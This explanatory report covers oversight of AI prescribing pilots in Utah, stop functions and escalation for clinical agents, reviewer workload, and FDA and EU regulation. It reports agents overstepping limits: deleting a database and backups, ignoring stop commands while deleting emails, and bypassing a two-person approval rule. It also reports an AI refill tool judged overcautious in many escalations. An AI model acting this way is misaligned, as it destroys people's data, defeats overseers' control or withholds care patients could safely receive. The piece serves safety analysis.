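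Nolla described the stages in its own announcement, which The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes:

| Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks |
| Up to the 500th | The app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
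| All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

The app also has "hard stops", fixed rules that block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no missed hard stops and the state's written approval. Its announcement also lists zero serious adverse events as a condition. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription before release.

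On the FDA's four-step scale, the app moves from action under clinician supervision to nearly autonomous action. Acne creams are a sensible place to try this shift, since their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first *n* prescriptions. The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the app could have been lucky. If each prescription has the same independent chance of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

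p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The result is about 3% for 100 prescriptions and about 0.6% for 500. Across 10,000 later prescriptions, those rates would mean 300 and 60 errors, respectively. The true figures could be much lower, but the error-free record alone does not rule these out.

The formula also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If a single reviewer catches only half, a clean record in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate near 6%. With two reviewers who each catch half independently, that figure falls to about 4%. Utah's use of two physicians helps, as long as they form their opinions separately and neither sees the app's choice first. Even then, they cannot catch a mistake that starts with the patient, such as a pregnancy left out of the questionnaire.

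Nolla needs only 95% agreement to advance, and with 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless, since dermatologists often differ over which cream to try first. The requirement for no missed hard stops tests the app only on patients who should have triggered one. If five of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the app stopped all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

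Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A test that large could include hundreds of patients who should trigger a hard stop, which would fill the biggest gap in the pilot. The test's value depends on who chose the cases and who decided the right answers.

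The monthly samples can reveal a pattern of errors but would miss most individual ones. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Over a year at that rate, the samples would contain about six of the 60 errors, enough for the state to notice a pattern. The other 54 patients would have to rely on the app, the pharmacist or their own complaints to bring the error to light. Any major software update would also weaken the evidence from the first 500 patients, because it came from an older version.

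### Early results from prescription refills

Utah has had longer experience with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. TechTarget reported that in the first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician.

At least one of two reviewing physicians agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, according to a post on Human Progress. This is a generous standard because it counts renewals that one of the physicians disagreed with. If the two judged independently, each could have disagreed with about 17% of the renewals, because both would then disagree on only 3% (0.17 × 0.17). If they tended to object to the same cases, each may have disagreed much less often.

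According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair result for a routine task, but it limits what review can show. Where physicians often disagree, a disagreement with the AI may mean that the AI was wrong, that the physician was wrong, or that either choice was acceptable. The state could learn more by tracking what happened to the patients.

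The physicians also judged the AI overcautious in 31% of the cases it had escalated, or about 9% of all cases. Without a physician, those patients might not have received a renewal they could safely have had.

Utah has since made the test stricter. Doctronic could originally move to later review after 250 renewals in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of approved drugs at 191, so this would have been little more than one renewal per drug on average. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals. If all 250 were free of errors, the plausible error rate within that group would be at most about 1.2%.

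People outside the company also influenced the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about it in April 2026. They wanted the state to suspend the pilot and complained that nobody had consulted them. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. But some members had objected to particular drugs, and the state later removed two, butalbital and flecainide. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose now oversees the prescription reviews.

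### Errors nobody notices and stops that do not stop

Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents by what went wrong between the person and the system. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it. In 42, someone tried and failed to stop the system or hand control to a person. One incident can appear in several groups, and the counts cover only publicly recorded incidents, so they don't measure how often each failure happens.

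Some actions happen too fast for any monitor to stop them. One coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. A person could have prevented the deletion only beforehand, by refusing to approve it or by not giving the agent the access it needed.

Other agents kept going after someone told them to stop. A researcher watched an agent begin deleting her email and repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, which had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a software agent kept sending out technicians who were not needed while staff tried to stop it, and shutting it down did not recall the technicians already on the road.

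A potassium agent could fail in the same ways. If the doctor types "stop" into a chat window, the message may wait until the current step finishes, and the language model may misread it. Orders that have already reached the pharmacy will go ahead regardless. A working stop function should run outside the model, cut off the agent's access to the ordering system, cancel unfilled orders, and list those that someone must follow up by telephone. For an agent that controls a pump or ventilator, stopping also means switching to a safe fallback mode.

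Hospitals should test the stop function as they would a fire alarm. Staff can start a run on a test patient, press stop halfway through and count how many tool calls still go out. They should repeat this when the network is slow and when several orders are under way, because someone is likely to need the stop function then.

Supervisors also need ways to limit an agent without shutting it down completely. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that people often had to choose between letting an agent run and turning it off. Staff on a ward that depends on the agent will hesitate to turn it off, so a doctor should be able to pause it for one patient or one drug, or let it read results but not place orders.

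To use any of these controls in time, the doctor needs a simple display of what the agent has done, is doing and will do next. A message such as "Will order 40 mmol potassium for Anna Morgan in two minutes, based on a result of 2.9 from 06:10" gives the doctor specific details to check and a deadline for intervening, whereas "Working on Anna Morgan's potassium" is too vague.

An approval step can also fail because of how the hospital sets up the agent's login. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve certain changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A clinical agent should have its own login, without the right to sign orders, so that it cannot approve its own proposals in a doctor's name.

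### Handing the case to a clinician

When a person monitors an agent without approving each action, the agent often decides when to call for help. Goodman and Morgan, who study the safety of medical AI, compare this kind of supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), they argue that AI is much worse at recognising its own limits than at answering medical questions.

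Fixed escalation rules reduce this dependence. Utah's prescribing pilots must pass a case to a person if the patient's condition seems worse, if the identity or record does not match, or if the patient asks for a human. The agreements also count an escalation as the tool working correctly, so a company gains nothing by escalating less. The potassium agent could have similar rules for a sudden change in the result, failing kidneys or a second failed attempt to place an order. Rules cannot cover every unusual patient, so the agent should still be free to escalate for other reasons.

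The clinician then has to understand a case that another person or an AI agent has been handling. If the alert reads only "Potassium order needs review", the clinician has to reconstruct the case. A long transcript is little better on a night shift. A useful handover might read: "Potassium 2.9 at 06:10. Kidney function has worsened since yesterday. I have placed no order. The protocol dose is 40 mmol, but it assumes normal kidneys. Please choose a dose by 07:00." The clinician should be able to open the laboratory results directly from the message, in case the summary is wrong.

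Nobody yet knows the best format for presenting AI output to clinicians. Goodman and Morgan ask, for example, whether clinicians do better with bullet points or short summaries, and whether an AI should list every possible diagnosis or only the most likely ones. They want controlled studies of such choices, because clinicians can miss the problem when given too little information or too much, and too much can also lead to unnecessary tests.

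A handover is complete only when a named person accepts the case, not when the agent sends a message. Until then, the agent should keep its orders on hold and continue to watch for new results. If nobody accepts within a set time, the software should call the next person on the list. Otherwise the agent may record that it has escalated the case while the doctor on duty is in surgery, leaving nobody in charge of the patient.

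### How much one person can review

Supervision takes time that hospitals may have hoped to save. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to reduce routine paperwork and improve coordination, but also to add the work of monitoring, checking and handling difficult exceptions. These are expectations rather than measurements, but they point to a real risk that if the agent handles all the easy cases, the clinician's remaining work could be shorter but more exhausting.

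A hospital can calculate a rough limit. If a proper check takes *t* minutes and a reviewer can give a fraction *u* of each hour to checking, the most they can review in an hour is:

orders per hour = 60 × u ÷ t

A doctor who needs three minutes to check an order and has half of each hour free can check ten orders an hour. If the agent proposes 40 an hour, the hospital needs four such doctors or must let the agent do less. Without a limit, the queue will grow and the doctor will start checking each order in 45 seconds, which is probably too little time to open the laboratory result. The software should therefore slow the agent down when the queue is full and put urgent or dangerous orders first.

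In Utah's pilot, 1,000 prescriptions would require 2,000 physician reviews at the first stage and about 100 at the last, where supervision is loosest, plus any reviews of escalations and side effects. This reduction is much of what makes a cheap service possible. The state's control over each move to a later stage therefore matters, because a company has a strong reason to advance quickly.

Hospitals should also measure whether reviewers actually check each order. Two signs are how long they spend on it and whether they open the source data. A better test is to mix a few deliberately faulty orders for fictional patients into the queue, with software that keeps them from reaching the pharmacy. If reviewers approve half of these orders, the approval step catches only about half of such errors, and the hospital can reduce the reviewers' workload or add an automated check.

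### Does a nominal supervisor only take the blame?

Every prescription from Nolla's app carries a clinician's name, although the company's chief executive acknowledges that no person writes it. In the final stage, a physician will review only about one in ten prescriptions. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in the later phases of Doctronic's refill program, the AI will similarly decide independently while a company physician remains the listed prescriber.

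Critics see such a person mainly as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who bears responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The clinicians whom Mache and colleagues interviewed worried that they would delegate the action to an agent but keep the responsibility. Harm from an agent may also involve its developer, the company that installed it, the hospital and the clinician, with no clear division of liability among them (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*), and the named clinician is the easiest of these to find.

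The criticism is strongest when the supervisor cannot change anything. A physician who must approve 40 orders an hour, or whose name goes on prescriptions they never see, does not protect the patient from individual errors. The name may even do harm if it leads a pharmacist to assume that a doctor has checked the prescription.

But removing the person would not solve this problem. Patients and pharmacists need someone qualified to call when a prescription looks wrong, and Utah requires its refill companies to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. A physician who could lose their licence also has a reason to insist on better safeguards. Utah makes the companies in its pilots share the cost of AI-related harm with the physician by requiring them to have malpractice cover for it or insure themselves, and their terms of use cannot broadly disclaim liability.

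Much of the disagreement goes away if catching errors in individual cases and taking responsibility for the whole system are separate jobs. The head of a hospital laboratory is responsible for the machines, the quality checks and the decision to stop testing when something looks wrong, but does not read every potassium result. A physician could reasonably supervise a prescribing app in the same way. They would need the error and complaint figures, a say in how many cases people review, and the power to suspend the app the same day without the company's consent. A physician who lacks that power should not be the prescriber of record.

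## How regulators assess these devices before and after release

A physician who can suspend a prescribing app still depends on an earlier decision that the app was safe enough to release. Regulators base such decisions largely on the manufacturer's evidence, which starts with a risk analysis. Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management.

### From hazard to harm

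In ISO 14971, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a potassium supplement. A *sequence of events* can expose a patient to it, and *harm* is the injury that may follow. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Makers often split the probability in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a sequence of events exposes a patient to the hazard, and P₂ is the probability that the exposure causes harm. Suppose an agent orders potassium for the wrong patient once in 100,000 orders, and one in 20 of those patients develops a dangerous heart rhythm. The probability of harm per order is 0.00001 × 0.05, or one in two million.

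The maker then adds *risk controls* in the standard's order of preference. Safe design comes first, such as giving the agent no tool that can place orders for other patients. Protective measures, such as a pre-execution gate, come second. Warnings and training come last because they work only if people follow them. The maker must also check that each control creates no new hazard, such as a gate delaying an urgent order.

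Engineers can list the main dangerous sequences for a single-drug insulin controller. But an agent that makes six calls, each to any of 15 tools, has 15⁶ possible call sequences, or about 11.4 million, without counting the different inputs it could give each tool. The manufacturer cannot estimate P₁ for a sequence that nobody has identified.

Working backwards from the harm helps identify where to place a control. Every sequence in which the agent gives potassium to the wrong patient must pass through the ordering tool, so one control there covers them all, including those missing from the list. This does not work for omissions, because the agent makes no call for the control to check.

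### What the FDA is considering

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers testing a device on every conceivable input impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering an approach modelled on the assessment of doctors, who pass exams and work under supervision but are not tested on every possible case beforehand.

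The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. Formal policy may be years away. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is formal guidance, both broad and on specific topics.

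In addition to its scale of independence, the paper has a scale for the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that only gives advice can still rank high on this second scale. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high.

The FDA may also rank a function higher if its users cannot easily check the output. That could apply to software for patients and, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), to laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing. Wearers of the faulty glucose sensors, for example, could not tell from the display that a reading was incorrectly low.

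Lenz compares the two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the software's independence affects whether someone catches an error, not how often the software makes one. A well-tested dose calculator acting alone might harm fewer patients than an unreliable agent whose orders a busy doctor signs. Covington adds that the paper does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three US risk classes for devices.

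### Exams for software

The first stage of assessment would be *benchmarking*, or testing the device on prepared cases rather than patients. Innolitics lists ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on consistency across patients and wordings, and one on agents. Makers would choose the ones that fit their product. Several elements penalise errors in both directions, so a device could fail by refusing reasonable requests as well as by answering dangerous ones.

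Makers would test the device as they intend to deploy it, not only the underlying model. This matters for agents because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions, as the identifier experiments showed.

Innolitics paraphrases the agentic element as covering planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors and stopping for a human check before an irreversible action. To test the potassium agent, an assessor could have the ordering system accept an order but report a timeout. A safe agent would look for the existing order before trying again. The assessor could also leave out the doctor's signature and see whether the agent submits the order anyway.

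Assessors would need to repeat such tests many times, because a short record without failures proves little, as in Utah's pilots. If an agent skips the human check in one run out of 50, an assessor would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A check enforced by fixed code should need fewer runs.

The FDA's paper also suggests that the grader of the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, even if the grader is a language model. That removes a conflict of interest, but AI judges from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. According to Innolitics, the paper also warns that public test questions risk data contamination, which can happen when a model has already seen the questions in training.

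### Confirmation in the clinic

A device that scores well in testing may not perform as well in a clinic, so the second stage would be *clinical confirmation*. The first two columns below follow Innolitics' account of the FDA's five options, from least to most rigorous. The third column applies those options to agents and is not part of the FDA's paper.

| Approach | How it works | What it could miss in an agent |
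|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | How staff and other software would have responded to its actions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live clinic, but its outputs do not affect care | The effects of its own orders, since none go out |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Faults in real hospital systems |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its work on real cases | Errors that are invisible without the tool calls |
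| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients while the device is in use | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Shadow deployment works better for testing software that reads scans than software that acts. Suppose the potassium agent orders a supplement in shadow mode. The patient does not receive it, so the next potassium result is still low unless a doctor has separately ordered treatment. In real use, the agent's order would have changed that result, so each further step makes the test less realistic. A simulated record system can respond to the agent's orders, but it cannot reproduce a real ward. A cautious maker would therefore use both methods, then begin real use with a person approving each order.

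The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. It is asking how large clinical tests should be and what to compare a device with when a question has no single correct answer. Options include the consensus of a panel of clinicians and the performance of a typical clinician.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The most consequential proposal would let the FDA "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in exchange for more monitoring once patients are using the device. Crowell & Moring describe three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and checking whether performance declines as patients, data or software change.

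Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly supports exchanging studies before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring continues and can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that studies can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything.

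The argument is sound as far as it goes, but patients are exposed to the errors until someone detects them. The number of extra faulty actions is roughly:

actions per day × rise in the error rate × days until someone stops it

Suppose an agent places 500 orders a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 2%, adding five faulty orders a day. If the maker repeats its tests every 90 days, as many as 450 additional faulty orders could go out before the next test. Accepting less evidence before release is therefore easier to justify for an agent that orders acne cream than for one that orders potassium, and even then only if monitoring is frequent and someone can stop the device quickly.

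Repeating the original tests also does little to reveal a fault that they missed. If no test case involved a patient with failing kidneys, the agent could mishandle such patients from its first day and keep passing the tests. The reviews of real cases could find this problem if the reviewers see enough patients and the underlying records.

Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

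### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes as a way of thinking about risk but does not want them to become a new classification system by default. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns that companies will design around the boundary instead of the actual risk if a small difference in placement brings a much heavier burden.

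The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test whether a device can do specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, without implying that it has a doctor's general ability. This seems right for agents, since a high score for medical knowledge does not show that software will handle a timeout safely. But narrow task tests can miss failures that occur when an agent moves between tasks it performs well separately.

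The Chamber and the FDA also disagree about software that patients use. The Chamber argues that software should not count as riskier merely because a patient uses it, and that how its output leads to treatment matters more. An app that prepares questions for the next appointment is safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose today. But the FDA's concern still applies to the second app, because its user may be unable to recognise a bad dose.

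Provider groups urged the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This argument is convincing for faults in the model or its instructions, which a hospital can rarely inspect, but less so for the hospital's own choices, such as giving the agent a login with too much access or assigning one doctor to review 40 orders an hour.

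The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that, in comments on an earlier request in 2025, the trade association AdvaMed and other industry groups argued that existing quality rules were enough. Lenz identifies a gap in those rules. They require a maker to verify a released device again when its design changes, but the performance of generative AI can drift without any distinct change.

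### Doubts about legal authority

The FDA's paper leaves open whether the agency already has the power to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for design and testing before release fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would "almost certainly" require changes to the law.

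The FDA can already order surveillance of certain devices whose failure could seriously harm patients, and it can attach monitoring requirements to some types of device. It is unclear whether these powers cover routine, continuing checks on a whole category of software. If the FDA relaxed its requirements before release under the proposed exchange, and a court later limited its power to require monitoring, patients would have neither protection.

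### Changes that the FDA clears in advance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device usually has to apply again, unless the FDA has already accepted the change in a predetermined change control plan like UpDoc's. In the plan, the maker describes each change, the tests the new version must pass, and the expected effect on benefits and risks.

Covington notes that predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) appeared in practice as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Their limits are still disputed. McCarty (2025) reports in *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA’s AI PCCP guidance* that AdvaMed in 2025 called the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices "inconsistent with the statutory authority".

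A plan for future changes to an agent could cover a new laboratory format or a reworded instruction, with a fixed set of tests for each. Adding a tool is harder to justify in advance. If a potassium agent gains a tool for stopping other drugs, it can combine that tool with all its existing ones, so testing the new tool alone would miss most of the new sequences of actions. The maker should retest the whole agent, and would probably need to submit a new application for a change of this size.

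### When the supplier changes the model

Many device makers use a language model that another company runs, and that company can update the model without asking them. A change control plan works badly for these updates because it covers changes that the maker chooses and schedules. A supplier's update may change the device overnight even though the maker's own code stays the same.

The FDA holds the maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, even if another company built the AI model. It has asked how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's changes, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for advance notice of changes and for *version pinning*, under which the supplier keeps providing one fixed version. Pinning only delays the change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. A maker can avoid this problem by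 running a downloadable model on its own servers, but it then has to maintain the model and find flaws in it without the supplier's help.

A maker can also test for unannounced changes. Innolitics has proposed repeating a performance test every night. How well this protects patients depends on the number of cases tested. Suppose the maker runs 400 new cases each night, the normal error rate is 1%, and an alarm sounds at nine or more errors. By chance alone, the alarm would sound on about 2% of nights. If an update doubled the error rate to 2%, the alarm would have about a 40% chance of sounding each night and would take two or three nights on average to sound. At 500 orders a day, about a dozen extra orders would be faulty before then, compared with as many as 450 under quarterly tests.

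However, an update might raise the agent's average score while causing a serious problem, such as making it more likely to order without a signature. The nightly cases should so include dangerous situations, and a single failure in one of those should be enough to stop the agent. If a checking agent runs on the same supplier's model, one update can weaken both agents at once, which is another common-cause failure.

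The FDA has suggested a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File* to give its reviewers more information. A model supplier would send the agency confidential details, such as how it trained the model, where the model fails in healthcare and whether the supplier promises to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers with many patients may have more influence if they refuse to buy models from suppliers that don't give notice of changes.

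### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act divides some of these responsibilities between makers and hospitals. It treats AI in a medical device as *high-risk* if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as most software that guides diagnosis or treatment does.

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

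- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Hospitals have separate duties under Article 26. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A doctor with 45 seconds per order arguably lacks that support, however good the maker's display is.

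Article 14 allows an agent to take medical actions, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one, as long as someone can understand, override and stop the agent. The Act sets no time limit for intervening, so if an action quickly becomes irreversible, the maker has to argue from its risk analysis that oversight would be effective.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, has no general equivalent. It requires makers to manage risks, reduce errors in use and show that software performs reliably, but it does not mention AI. It also does not require a hospital to appoint someone with the authority to override the software. A maker might add a stop function to address a risk it has identified, but the regulation does not impose the list in Article 14.

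In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements to device law through later rules. Supporters of the move want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of obligations. The two sets do overlap on risk management and documentation, but much less on human oversight. The hospital's duties are most at risk of being lost, because device law deals mainly with manufacturers and has no obvious place for those duties.

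In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay gives makers more time to prepare, but agents may reach European wards before Article 14 applies to them. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. It may be unclear whether a supplier's update counts as such a change, since it could change how the device behaves without the maker redesigning anything.

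### Incident reports and harm between components

After release, regulators rely heavily on reports of harm. In the United States, a maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause such harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. EU device law usually gives makers 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death or a serious threat to public health.

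These systems work best when one product visibly breaks. Suppose Anna Morgan's heart stops after she receives potassium that she did not need, and that different companies made each program involved:

| Component | What its maker would find | Why a report might not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record system | The search for "Morgan" returned both patients | US law does not treat many record functions as devices |
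| Agent | It read a genuine result and placed a permitted order | The maker may not have the hospital's logs |
| Dose calculator | The dose was correct for a potassium of 2.9 | The calculator did what its specification required |
| Order form | The patient, drug and dose passed every check | It recorded no fault |

US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Each maker could conclude in good faith that its own product did not malfunction, even though the products together harmed a patient. Serious injuries must be reported even without a malfunction, but someone must first suspect that the device contributed. Anna's kidney disease can raise potassium by itself, so her doctors may never look at the order.

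The US report form centres on a suspect device, and its space for other products in use at the time is easily left blank. The public notice about Abbott's sensors did not establish whether any injured person was using an automated insulin system, which an investigator would need to know to trace the error from sensor to pump. Mondaq's October 2026 article notes that limited information about a supplier's language model also makes it difficult to attribute an error to the device itself.

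The AI Act will add little to incident reporting for medical devices. Its reporting duty for these devices covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to device law. Its requirement to keep logs for at least six months may be more useful, because a hospital that discovers the wrong chart weeks later can still reconstruct what happened.

Hospitals can make these failures easier to find by giving each run one identifier that every program records with its tool calls. After an injury, staff could retrieve the complete trajectory and send it to every maker whose product was involved. Hospitals should also share near misses with the makers. If a hospital's gate blocks a potassium order that an agent based on another patient's result, US rules do not require the hospital to report it, and the agent's maker may never learn that its product opened the wrong chart.
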